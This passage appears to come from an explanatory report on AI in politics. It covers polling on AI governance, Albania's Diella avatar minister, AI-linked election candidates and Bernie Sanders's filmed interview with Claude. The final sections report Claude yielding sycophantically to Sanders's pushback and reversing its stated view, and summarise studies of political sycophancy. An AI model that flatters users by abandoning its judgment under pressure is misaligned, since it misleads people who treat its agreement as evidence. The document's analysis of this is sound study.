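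This seems to conflict with the loss of trust in the outreach experiment, but participants there were judging an unnamed organisation, and knew only that it disagreed with them and how it had contacted them. Most Americans already have firm opinions of the Democratic and Republican parties, and one more fact does little to change them. A new advocacy group or a committee formed to pass a ballot measure would probably lose more trust.

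### How much political power people would give an AI

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said AI should play no role at all in "making decisions about how to govern the country", 23% said a small role, 4% said a big role, and 13% were unsure. Only 15% wanted AI to have no role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits. So people object much more to letting AI decide how to govern than to letting the government use it.

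Some polls appear to show much more enthusiasm. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a survey of likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market campaign group. According to the Washington Times (2025), the pollsters asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", voters would back a plan to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most policy decisions. In response, 41% said yes and 49% said no. The opening condition prompts people to imagine a better system than any they have used, and the survey excluded voters aged 40 or over.

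An older claim that half of Europeans would replace their members of parliament with algorithms comes from a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. Majorities opposed the idea in Britain (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%). The survey predates ChatGPT, so few participants had talked to a capable chatbot.

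Small changes in wording can make a large difference to survey results. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The project's annual review, *Democracy and AI*, gives a figure of 58% for "local elected representatives". People who agree with either statement may be expressing a low opinion of politicians more than a wish to be governed by AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes that voters have shown little interest in the AI candidates that have stood so far.

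Support for AI in political decisions is higher when humans keep most of the power. The same paper cites research from 2024 in which more than 60% of participants would accept a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. In three British studies, *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* found that people wanted AI to advise politicians, citizens and experts, and to have considerably less say than any of them.

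### Why a machine might seem out of place

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's explanation starts with what people expect of a human campaigner. Voters can take a volunteer's visit as a sign that the volunteer believes in the cause, though the volunteer may also be following a strategy. A chatbot has no conviction of its own, and would argue the opposite case just as fluently if the campaign rewrote its instructions. In a YouGov survey from 31 March to 2 April 2026, only 23% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions. The German study offers some further support for this explanation, because the penalty was smaller among people who thought AI could develop a personality or a sense of morals.

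People can also hold a human campaigner to account. A canvasser who lies to a neighbour risks embarrassment and a damaged reputation, but a chatbot runs neither risk. The campaign is still responsible for what its chatbot writes, but the voter can't confront a person during the conversation.

A campaign can run a thousand copies of a chatbot at once. Their number shows only what the campaign was willing to pay for, whereas a thousand volunteers knocking on doors show that a thousand people cared enough to give up an evening.

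None of these reasons is unique to AI. Paid canvassers may not believe their script, and a campaign can print millions of leaflets without offending anyone. Chatbots are new in that they combine the scale of a leaflet with the form of a personal conversation, in which people expect the speaker to mean what they say.

The experiments show that people think chatbots don't belong in campaigning, but not which of these reasons matters most. Researchers could test the role of accountability by telling some participants that a named official reads the chatbot's conversations and answers for its mistakes. If the penalty shrank, accountability would be part of the explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used a similar approach for decisions on tax, welfare and bail, with separate conditions for dependence on AI and for people's ability to contest or assess its decisions.

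### Persuading some voters and losing the trust of others

There is little doubt that a chatbot can persuade people who talk to it. The AI systems tested by Hackenburg and colleagues beat champion debaters and raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. They increased the share of a £1 bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, 14.7 points more than the canvassers did.

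A campaign's chatbot can persuade only the people who talk to it, but anyone who hears about it can disapprove. Chen and colleagues therefore treat getting voters to engage as a separate step from persuading them. Getting them to engage can be hard. When Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to recruit for their eight-week chatbot study, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the study paid participants. Many people ignore any email from a stranger, so the low enrollment is weak evidence about attitudes toward AI, but campaigns also have to get strangers to respond.

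In an invented example, a campaign's chatbot talks to 5,000 voters and wins over 4% of them, a gain of 200 votes. Another 200,000 voters read about the chatbot in the news, and 0.2% are annoyed enough to switch sides, a loss of 400. The campaign ends up 200 votes worse off, although researchers who studied only the chatbot's users would correctly conclude that it was persuasive.

Nobody knows how many votes a campaign would lose through this disapproval. The participants in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment only read a few sentences about an encounter, so their disapproval might fade during a useful conversation, or never affect their vote. An established party could lose almost no votes, given how little partisans punished even deception. The loss of trust may also matter even if it doesn't change votes. A chatbot can make someone more favourable to free bus travel but less inclined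 to believe the next message from the group campaigning for it.

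## AI systems put forward as candidates and ministers

Albania has had an AI with a ministerial title since September 2025, and voters in Japan, Britain and Wyoming have been able to vote for candidates who promised to let an AI guide their decisions. In each case a person held the office or stood for it, as the law required. These cases are real, whereas people in the outreach experiments judged political chatbots they had to imagine. They differ in who built the system, who chose its positions and how independent it was supposed to be.

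### Albania's virtual minister

Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's public services website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft, which supplied language models from OpenAI. AKSHI's staff wrote the scripts that guide its replies. A later version added a voice and an animated figure in folk costume. The agency reports directly to the prime minister, Edi Rama, according to Anliker, who covered the project for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

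On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella as a member of the new cabinet, responsible for public procurement, which is how the state buys goods, services and building work. Companies compete for these contracts through tenders, and Albanian officials have a reputation for favouring their friends. AP quoted Rama as promising that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Brussels Signal (2025) reported that AI would gradually take over from ministries in choosing the winners.

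Rama argued for Diella mostly on the grounds that it had no salary, no personal interests and no cousins to favour. "We are a country of cousins", he said in January 2026, in remarks reported in Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a *New York Times* article. Tirana Times (2025) described the promise as immunity to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

Rama also called Diella "my daughter" and "very loyal to her father". He was presumably joking, but this describes the arrangement better than the talk of independence did. Diella was not on the list of ministers when President Bajram Begaj approved the cabinet on 15 September. The decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

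### A speech in the prime minister's time

Three days later Rama asked parliament to let Diella speak. In his address, published by the Albanian Government, he explained that "my speech time is the only moment when she can address Parliament", because the decree had placed Diella under the prime minister's responsibility. The screens in the chamber then showed a video of the avatar.

In a scripted speech to parliament, the avatar of Diella, Albania's AI-generated minister, answered critics who had called its appointment unconstitutional. It said that the constitution speaks of duties and transparency but "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*), so ministers should be judged by how they serve the public. The Independent quotes the avatar as claiming to have "no personal ambition or interests", yet Koha's *"Diella"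 speaks in the Assembly* reports that it also complained that being called unconstitutional "has hurt me". These claims conflict, because a speaker with no interests would have nothing to be hurt about. The speech appealed both to the trust people might give a machine and to the sympathy they might give an insulted colleague.

Nobody outside the government seems to know who wrote the speech. Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) noted that the origin of the speech and the way the video was made were both unclear. A language model or a speechwriter may have written it. In either case, Diella was the named speaker and Rama was the publisher, since the video could be shown only at his request and during his speaking time.

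Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Gazment Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party's parliamentary group, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a façade for government theft. The Independent noted that the opposition had not explained how the government would use the avatar to hide corruption.

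Artan Fuga, a communications professor quoted by DW, thought the avatar had worked as a distraction. The opposition disputed the legitimacy of the May election and could have spent the session attacking the government over that or its programme, but it "found itself debating an avatar". If Fuga is right, Diella was politically useful that day without persuading anyone. However, the same members might well have disrupted the session over something else. Rama began the address by warning them against table-banging, so the government evidently expected trouble.

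### Who holds the office

Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, according to DW. GhanaWeb's *Albania appoints first-ever AI minister; here's what it seeks to tackle* (2025), which carries a BBC report, says ministers must be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18 and therefore calls the AI minister's appointment symbolic. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that an "AI minister" had no constitutional basis, because a minister answers to citizens and an algorithm cannot.

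If the decree makes Rama responsible for everything Diella does, then no power has passed to a machine, and "minister" is just the name of a government software project. On that reading, Diella is not an independent minister, which was the claim that made the appointment interesting. Unlike a human minister, Diella cannot argue with the prime minister in cabinet, or resign and explain why in public, unless Rama's government arranges it.

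Democratic Party members of parliament challenged the decision on Diella's functioning in the Constitutional Court. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority and left the decision in force, Sheshi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e PD për “Diellën”*. Diella can therefore continue, with Rama answerable for it.

### What Diella has decided

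No public evidence shows that Diella has decided a tender. Its official profile on the Albanian Government website lists 972,000 interactions with users by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing its digital seal. These figures cover its work as an assistant, before it became a minister, and the e-Albania system generated the documents themselves. The profile lists better access to services and the digitisation of state records as part of Diella's mission, but doesn't mention procurement.

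In October 2025, the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW, "Right now, Diella is just a chatbot." By then, the Albanian government had published nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reported in February that Semanaj still saw no public evidence of autonomous decisions. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had promised Diella's decisions would be auditable but had yet to set out fully how it would oversee tenders.

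According to Koha's summary of the *New York Times* article, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations believed the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. But the summary also says Diella is expected to assess bids soon, so it is hard to see which decisions could have improved. Better results from ordinary electronic procurement may have been credited to the avatar.

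Rama's own statements also suggest that the main promise is still unfulfilled. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that the prime minister told the UN in September 2026 that Diella was meant to make services more accessible and the state more accountable. At a forum in Paris that November, he described procurement carried out entirely with AI as an aim, according to 24 Orë's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*. 24 Orë's *“Më pak burokraci”- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri* reports that the government had meanwhile presented a new model of centralised purchasing through a video message from the avatar, which is a spokesperson's role and doesn't require the ability to judge bids.

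In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant with 83 children", meaning assistants that would take notes and advise members of parliament. Rama's Socialists hold 83 of parliament's 140 seats.

### The agency and the actor

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. IntelliNews, drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that the two officials and two technology company owners faced charges but nobody had yet been indicted.

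The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and no one has accused the chatbot of steering a contract. The case still matters to the claim of incorruptibility because the accusations involve AKSHI, the agency running Diella. Any system that chose between bids would depend on an agency to store the bids, set the criteria and maintain the software.

Alfapress' *New York Times*, another summary of the American article, raises the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. It also quotes an expert who thought the scandal reflected rather well on Albania, since the government had not interfered with the investigation and the allegations had come out. That is a fair defence of Albania's prosecutors, but they are humans with legal powers to search and arrest, and Diella had no known part in the case.

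The avatar's face caused a separate dispute. It belongs to Anila Bisha, an actor for almost 40 years, who signed a contract in December 2024 for the use of her image and voice. Bisha says the contract covered a chatbot on e-Albania for one year, and that she was watching the cabinet presentation at home when she learned the avatar had been made a minister. She is suing for €1 million, and the government says the claim has no basis. She told Shehu that she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament, and that strangers now call her "Minister Diella".

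Nobody has voted for or against Diella, so the public response is hard to measure. Arise News quotes two Facebook comments from the first days: "Even Diella will be corrupted in Albania" and "Stealing will continue and Diella will be blamed." Two comments can't represent a country's opinion, but neither writer treated Diella as independent of the people around it. Foreign officials were more impressed. In February 2026, the World Governments Summit in Dubai gave Diella an award for forward-looking innovation, chosen from more than 1,500 submissions. By Diella's first anniversary as a minister, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) was calling the investigation of Diella's creators an irony.

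### A Danish party for people who don't vote

The Synthetic Party, founded in Denmark in May 2022 by the philosopher and conceptual artist Asker Bryld Staunæs, did not present its AI as objective. Its figurehead was Leader Lars, a chatbot built by the artist collective Computer Lars. The party used texts published by Danish fringe parties since 1970 to generate its programme, and offered the result as a voice for the roughly 20% of Danes who, by its estimate, don't vote.

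The public could question Lars on the chat platform Discord. The programme included a universal basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average Danish salary. Some of its policies contradicted others, as one would expect from a model trained on parties that disagreed with each other. A human party leader would have had to choose between the conflicting policies, or at least explain the contradiction.

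The larger weakness is inferring what non-voters want from what fringe parties write. People who found a small party care enough about politics to write a manifesto, and non-voters could have voted for those parties but didn't. Some non-voters may stay at home because no party speaks for them, while others are ill, busy or content with how things are. A model trained on fringe manifestos can represent the views in them, but finding out what non-voters want would require asking them.

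Staunæs and colleagues chose the texts, so they had a large part in choosing the positions, even though they didn't write each one. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to stand in the November 2022 general election and had collected only about a dozen a few weeks beforehand. It never appeared on the ballot, so there is no vote total to interpret.

The Synthetic Party has done better as art, which is a reasonable way to judge a project that set out to make people think about AI in politics. In March 2025 it held a congress at an art gallery in Aarhus with AI parties from Japan, Sweden and Finland, among other countries. The congress also included a new version of Wiktoria Cukt, a virtual presidential candidate that Polish artists had invented for a 2001 campaign with the slogan "Politicians are unnecessary". The participants adopted a joint resolution with the help of a shared AI system.

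### Candidates who promised to follow an AI

In 2018 Michihito Matsuda stood for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, as the human behind an "AI mayor" that the campaign portrayed as a robot. The AI was supposed to evaluate residents' requests and so make policy more fairly than a politician would. Matsuda finished last of three candidates, only 444 votes behind the runner-up.

New Zealand's SAM dates from 2017. The entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen developed it with a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington and the software company Touch Tech, and planned to run it in the 2020 election. Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, a critical history published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that SAM promised "true representation" of what people wanted. Its social media accounts stopped posting in March 2018, and it never stood for election. Its makers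 revived the idea in 2023 as Parker Politics.

Kayser-Bril lists other announcements that came to little. A Russian YouTuber petitioned to put Alisa, an assistant made by the technology company Yandex, on the 2018 presidential ballot, but apparently never submitted the candidacy. In 2023 Romania's prime minister presented Ion, an "AI councillor" meant to summarise what citizens wanted, in a live conversation that turned out to have been staged.

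In Britain, the lawyer Andrew Gray stood in the Selby and Ainsty by-election of July 2023 as an "AI-powered" candidate. He proposed to take his positions from Polis, software that finds points of agreement in a large group. The positions would therefore have come from participating residents, and the software would have sorted them.

AI Steve was presented as a candidate in Brighton Pavilion at the 2024 general election, but the person standing was the businessman Steve Endacott. Neural Voice, a company he chaired, built the talking avatar, which also advertised what the company sold. Voters could discuss policy with it at any hour. The campaign would turn their suggestions into proposals, local volunteers would approve or reject them, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament accordingly. The avatar had Endacott's name and face, so it was more a way for voters to tell him what to do than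 an independent politician.

Victor Miller went further when running for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. Miller promised to let VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), a chatbot built on ChatGPT, make the decisions. A general-purpose model would have produced the positions, guided by Miller's instructions and the city documents it was given. OpenAI cut off Miller's access during the campaign for breaking its rules on political use. A company can withdraw the model a candidate relies on, and the voters of Cheyenne would have had no say in that.

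In the most recent case, Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, announced in September 2025 that an AI would replace its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, as leader. Ishimaru had stepped down after the party failed to win any seats in that summer's elections. Koki Okumura, a graduate student, became the formal leader and described his role as assisting the AI. The AI's planned role was fairly modest for a leader. It would make decisions such as how to distribute the party's resources, while members would remain free to choose their own political positions.

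### Reading the vote totals

| Contest | AI system | Human on the ballot | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, 2018 | "AI mayor" | Michihito Matsuda | 4,013 | 9.3% |
| Selby and Ainsty by-election, 2023 | Polis | Andrew Gray | 99 | 0.3% |
| Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | AI Steve | Steve Endacott | 179 | 0.3% |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, primary, 2024 | VIC | Victor Miller | 327 | About 3% |

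These results are poor evidence that voters don't want to be governed by AI, although that may be true. All four candidates were outsiders without a major party behind them, and such candidates usually lose badly with or without AI. Nobody knows whether Endacott would have won more or fewer votes in Brighton without AI Steve.

Matsuda's 9.3% is also weak evidence of enthusiasm. The incumbent won about 80% of the vote in Tama, and anyone who wanted a change had only two other candidates to choose from. Some of Matsuda's 4,013 voters may have trusted a machine to be fair, while others may have disliked both of the other candidates or thought a robot mayor was funny, but the ballots don't record their reasons.

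Publicity also complicates the comparison. An AI candidate gets international press coverage that an ordinary independent would not, so its campaign could gain votes from the attention even if the AI itself put voters off. A popular human candidate can also win votes despite using an unpopular AI. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, won about 155,000 votes for governor of Tokyo in 2024 while using an AI avatar to answer voters' questions. Anno was the candidate, so hardly anyone would count those as votes for the avatar.

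Unlike these elections, a survey experiment could isolate how an AI's role affects support for a candidate. Researchers could show people the same candidate with the same programme, and tell only half of them that an AI would make the decisions. With 1,000 people in each group and support of around 10%, they could usually detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. A difference of a few tenths of a point, the size of Gray's and Endacott's entire vote shares, would be far too small to detect.

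In these elections, the candidates relied little on an AI having political opinions of its own. SAM, Polis and AI Steve were all supposed to collect the public's views, and voting for an AI has mostly meant voting for a person who promises to consult people by computer. VIC is the clearest exception, and it was a customised version of a commercial product.

### No cousins and no bank account

The argument that an AI official can't be corrupt appears in its purest form in Albania, but it has the same structure wherever someone offers a machine as a cleaner politician. The reasoning is that corrupt officials act for money, relatives or a party, and a machine has no bank account, family or party membership, so it has no reason to be corrupt. This argument uses the machine heuristic to justify giving a machine public office.

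The usual reply is that the machine's owner has all three. A program needs no motive of its own to favour a company if the person who controls it has one. Kayser-Bril argues that a secret system could even make corruption safer. Someone with access could alter the code or slip misleading examples into the training data so that certain bidders won, without leaving a trace. A minister who wants to steer a contract normally needs cooperative officials, any of whom might talk. Anliker reports that critics also worry that politicians could blame the AI for their own corrupt decisions.

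The strength of this reply depends on who is suspected. Suppose a clerk at a local office demands €20 to issue a certificate. The clerk doesn't control e-Albania, and a citizen who can get the certificate online never meets the clerk. Here the machine's lack of a bank account is an advantage, because the central government that controls the machine gains nothing from the clerk's bribe. Koha's account of Diella's everyday work describes roughly this benefit. But when the suspects are ministers or the heads of the agency that runs the system, they have both a motive and access to the system.

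The reply also leaves out that a tender can be corrupted even if the software picks the winner fairly. Somebody decides beforehand what to buy and who may compete, and losing companies can appeal afterwards. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors in the AKSHI case say that suspects used violence and threats to make competitors withdraw their appeals. The prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped for this purpose.

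Even if nobody can intimidate Diella, as Rama promised, criminals can still influence who wins a contract by intimidating the bidders. In a hypothetical example, three companies offer to do the same work for €10 million, €11 million and €14 million. Criminals threaten the two cheaper companies until they withdraw. A flawless AI then awards the contract for €14 million because the remaining bid meets every requirement.

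An AI could still help to reduce corruption, for instance by applying published criteria in the same way to every bid or by flagging tenders from which competitors keep withdrawing. For outsiders to trust the results, they would need to know which version of the system judged a bid and what instructions it received, and a losing company would need a way to have someone outside the government repeat the assessment. People want the same kinds of safeguards for human officials, whose honesty they also can't observe directly, and an AI's lack of relatives to favor doesn't make those safeguards unnecessary.

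## Chatbots quoted as witnesses for a cause

Anyone can quote a chatbot in support of a cause, hoping that its answers will make the cause a little more convincing. Whether the answers deserve any weight depends on how the person obtained them. Bernie Sanders's interview with Claude is a useful case because much of that process was filmed.

### Nine minutes with Claude

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, posted the video on 19 March 2026 with a caption that called an AI agent's words about the dangers of AI "shocking" and said they "should wake us up". By 24 March the video had about 2.6 million views on YouTube (Aiello, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn't Hold Back*). Carvão (2026) describes Sanders at one end of a long, glossy conference table, facing a smartphone in a microphone stand. The room is dark, the music is slightly sinister, and Claude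 answers in a young woman's voice.

Sanders introduced himself by name and asked how much information AI collects and what about it would surprise Americans. Claude replied that companies gather people's browsing history, location and purchases, and even how long they pause on a web page. It said companies feed all this into AI systems that build detailed profiles. When Sanders asked what the goal was, Claude answered, "Money, Senator. It's fundamentally about profit."

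Sanders then asked what this meant for democracy. According to IBTimes UK, Claude replied that campaigns can identify voters who are anxious about money or socially isolated and send them messages designed to exploit this. Next, he asked how people could trust AI companies to protect their privacy when those companies make money from personal information. The Mary Sue took the title of its article, *‘You really can’t’*, from Claude's answer.

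Sanders also asked about his own proposal, a moratorium on new AI data centres. Claude called this "a really tough question". It said a moratorium would buy time to write safeguards, but "the more targeted approach might be stronger". Under that approach, lawmakers could require explicit consent, limit what data companies may use for training, and let people see and delete their information.

Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent those safeguards. He said Claude might be right that rules would be better, but "it ain't going to happen", and asked whether a moratorium made sense given that. "You're absolutely right, Senator," Claude replied. "I was being naive about the political reality." It now called a moratorium "a pragmatic response to that problem".

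When Sanders repeated the question, he added a premise and asked what followed from it. A human adviser who preferred rules to a moratorium could reasonably support the moratorium once convinced that the rules would never pass.

But the same premise also counts against the moratorium, because companies that can block privacy rules would presumably try to block a halt to construction too. According to *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*, a New Republic article that strongly supports Sanders, his moratorium bill has little chance of passing because politicians fear the industry's election spending. An independent adviser would probably have raised this difficulty, but Claude called itself naive.

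Senator Bernie Sanders already held his position before the conversation. In a statement on 23 February, his office said he had proposed a moratorium "a few months ago". A draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is dated 24 March, five days after the video.

Some retellings soon left out Claude's preference for targeted rules. The Mary Sue reported that Claude agreed with Sanders about the moratorium and omitted its first answer. On Vox Populi, a blog that reposted the video, one reader urged legislators to act on what Claude and Sanders "have agreed on", and another wrote, "Bernie is right. Claude is right." A third distrusted the answers, saying the chatbot was trying to please the customer. These are only a few comments, but they show that some viewers counted Claude as a second voice for the moratorium.

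### The arguments over the video

The most detailed criticism is Masnick's Techdirt article, *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets*. Masnick argues that the staging imitates a congressional hearing and so presents Claude as a witness or whistleblower. He calls a chatbot "a mirror, not a source" because its answers mostly follow the framing of the questions. He did think Claude's first answer on the moratorium was perfectly reasonable.

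Masnick also found that Claude's account of companies that track purchases and browsing fits data brokers and advertising firms better than it fits Anthropic, which mainly sells subscriptions and access to its models. When Sanders asked about trusting AI companies, Claude described firms "whose entire business model depends on extracting value from your personal data". That is a poor description of Anthropic, the subject on which Claude should have been most reliable if it were a whistleblower.

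To show how much framing matters, Masnick interviewed Claude himself, first telling it that he was writing an article about how silly the Sanders interview was. This time Claude replied that trust in a company should be "earned and verified", and that Anthropic did not depend on making money from personal data. It called Sanders's questions leading and attributed its own reversal to social pressure. Masnick warned readers not to trust this interview either. He had disclosed his preparation, whereas nobody outside Sanders's team knows whether the team gave Claude any instructions before filming.

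*'Old Man Yells at Claude'*, from the conservative site RedState, makes a similar complaint about treating generated answers as sworn testimony. It accepts that data collection raises real concerns but points out that Claude putting them into complete sentences doesn't make them any more true.

The testimony seems persuasive partly because it looks like a confession. People tend to believe an employee who admits something damaging about an employer, since the employee could lose a job over it. Claude risks nothing comparable by criticising AI companies. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the senator's office cites a better witness, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who had said he would support a pause in AI development if other countries and companies paused too. Hassabis has a business at stake and has to answer for the remark, and the audience can infer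 something about his reasons from the condition he attached.

Sanders's defenders mostly argue that the video drew attention to a real problem. The New Republic says the video dramatises the technology by having the bot explain its own powers, and reports that for now Sanders wants to start a conversation more than pass a law. Gizmodo concedes that Sanders extracted no secrets from Anthropic but credits him with "keeping the issue front and center". In *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that Claude was "actually pretty good on the issues".

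This is a good defence of the first half of the video. Years earlier, reporters had documented most of what Claude described there, so viewers can check it without relying on Claude. The video's 2.6 million views are also a large audience for a lesson on data brokers. The defence is weaker for the moratorium, where the video offers Claude's change of mind but very little evidence. Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*, admired Sanders's grasp of the politics of AI but still called the interview "political theatre". Nobody seems to have tested whether the video changed viewers' opinions.

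### Sanders's name and Trump's name

Sanders gave his name in his opening question, which could have affected the rest of the conversation. In a comparison posted on X on 20 March, Will Manidis, the founder of an AI company, said that Claude "admits" to Sanders that it collects data on a huge scale, but tells the president that this is "mostly harmless" and that the real issue is Clearview, a facial recognition company.

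The post is the only original source for this test, and its text doesn't give the number of attempts or the instructions Claude received. Answers vary by chance, so one answer under each name is weak evidence, but Gizmodo presented the result as a general rule about how Claude treats the two men.

Fortunately, researchers have tested the same idea systematically. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues wrote 450 political dilemmas on subjects such as energy and welfare, and turned each into a short news item with evidence for both sides. They asked 13 models to comment on the items under four conditions:

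- the news item alone
- the item and a description of the user's political identity
- the item and a first-person opinion from the user
- the item with both the identity and the opinion

Three models, two of them also among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Subtracting the score for the news item alone gives the shift caused by the user's identity or opinion. Some models shifted more in response to identity and others in response to opinion, and how much a model shifted for one did not reliably predict how much it shifted for the other. Identity and opinion together generally had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. A hypothetical model that shifts by 1 point for identity and 2 points for opinion might shift by 2.5 points for both.

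Sanders supplied both a well-known political identity and, through his objection, a clear opinion. However, the 13 models did not include Claude, and each wrote a single comment instead of defending a position over several turns.

Timoneda's experiment included Claude, and its scripted users pressed twice for a direct answer. Claude still rarely took a side on abortion. It sometimes gave strongly conservative users a direct answer, but it did not adopt their view. So Claude doesn't simply give in to anyone who pushes. But all six systems in the experiment went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which suggests that their restraint on politics is a policy for particular topics. A question about data centres may not trigger that policy as reliably as one about abortion.

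### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy probably comes largely from the stage of training in which people rank a model's answers. As Timoneda explains, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Even a slight preference for agreement among the raters can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. In the standard version of the method, the reward model learns to score the agreeable answer higher by

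ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Fully optimised training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.20/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the chatbot can drift from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. This happens even though none of the raters wanted a flatterer, because the training amplifies their weak preference in every conversation.

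Developers try to counteract this, with mixed results. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including several leading ones from September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for what the user had in mind than against it, and newer models were no better or worse than older ones. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. Sycophancy appeared in 9% of those conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Neither study was about politics, and the rates in the Anthropic study varied too much by subject to assume they apply to it.

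The kind of pressure matters too. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replayed an answer that each of eleven leading models had committed to, with or without a line of pushback after it. The models that yielded most to an opposing opinion were not generally the ones that yielded most to a bare challenge. The effects were several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided. Claude's first answer on the moratorium suggests it was close to undecided, and Sanders responded with an argument as well as disapproval. Timoneda also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

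This evidence makes sycophancy the likely explanation for Claude's reversal, but one conversation can't prove it. A researcher would have to restart the conversation from Claude's first answer and vary the reply: Sanders's argument, an equally plausible argument for the opposite conclusion, "I disagree" with no reason, and a neutral request to answer again. If Claude changed its answer equally often after all three kinds of disagreement but kept it after the neutral request, that would be strong evidence of sycophancy.

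### When a chatbot's agreement is evidence

A chatbot's agreement is evidence for a claim only if the chatbot is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

Likelihood ratio = P(model agrees | claim is true) / P(model agrees | claim is false)

When a model agrees with a claim, viewers should multiply their odds that the claim is true by the ratio of how often the model agrees with true claims to how often it agrees with false ones. If a senator presses a model until it agrees with 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the ratio is 90/90 = 1. Watching the model agree should then leave a viewer's estimate unchanged, whether the viewer gave the claim a 50% chance of being true or a 20% chance.

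The table compares this with two other cases. All the numbers are invented.

| How the model behaves | Agrees if true | Agrees if false | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to pressure on any claim | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Yields less readily on false claims | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Answers a neutral question without pressure | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 64% |

A sycophantic model can therefore still provide some information if it is harder to push towards falsehoods than towards truths. The model that agrees least often is the most informative of the three. Masnick overstates the point when he calls the outputs of such interviews equally meaningless as evidence about policy, but a viewer who doesn't know the rates can't tell how informative the outputs are.

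The same rule applies to disagreement. Suppose a model contradicts a user's known opinion 30% of the time when the opinion is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. A contradiction is then three times as likely if the user is wrong. By this reasoning, Claude's first answer to Sanders about the moratorium may have been its most informative, since a tendency to agree with users can't explain it. Even that answer may not have been very informative, because a cautious model might write "Targeted rules would be better" about almost any proposed ban.

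A polite question can still be slanted. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests three ways a user can tilt a political question: contested terms, premises with a political slant, and information about the user. Sanders's question about trust assumed that AI companies use people's personal information to make money, and his name supplied information about the user. A more neutral test would start a new conversation, leave out the name, and ask how the effects of a moratorium compare with those of targeted rules. It would also ask the question in reverse, since a model that endorses both a moratorium and its opposite is just agreeing with the user.

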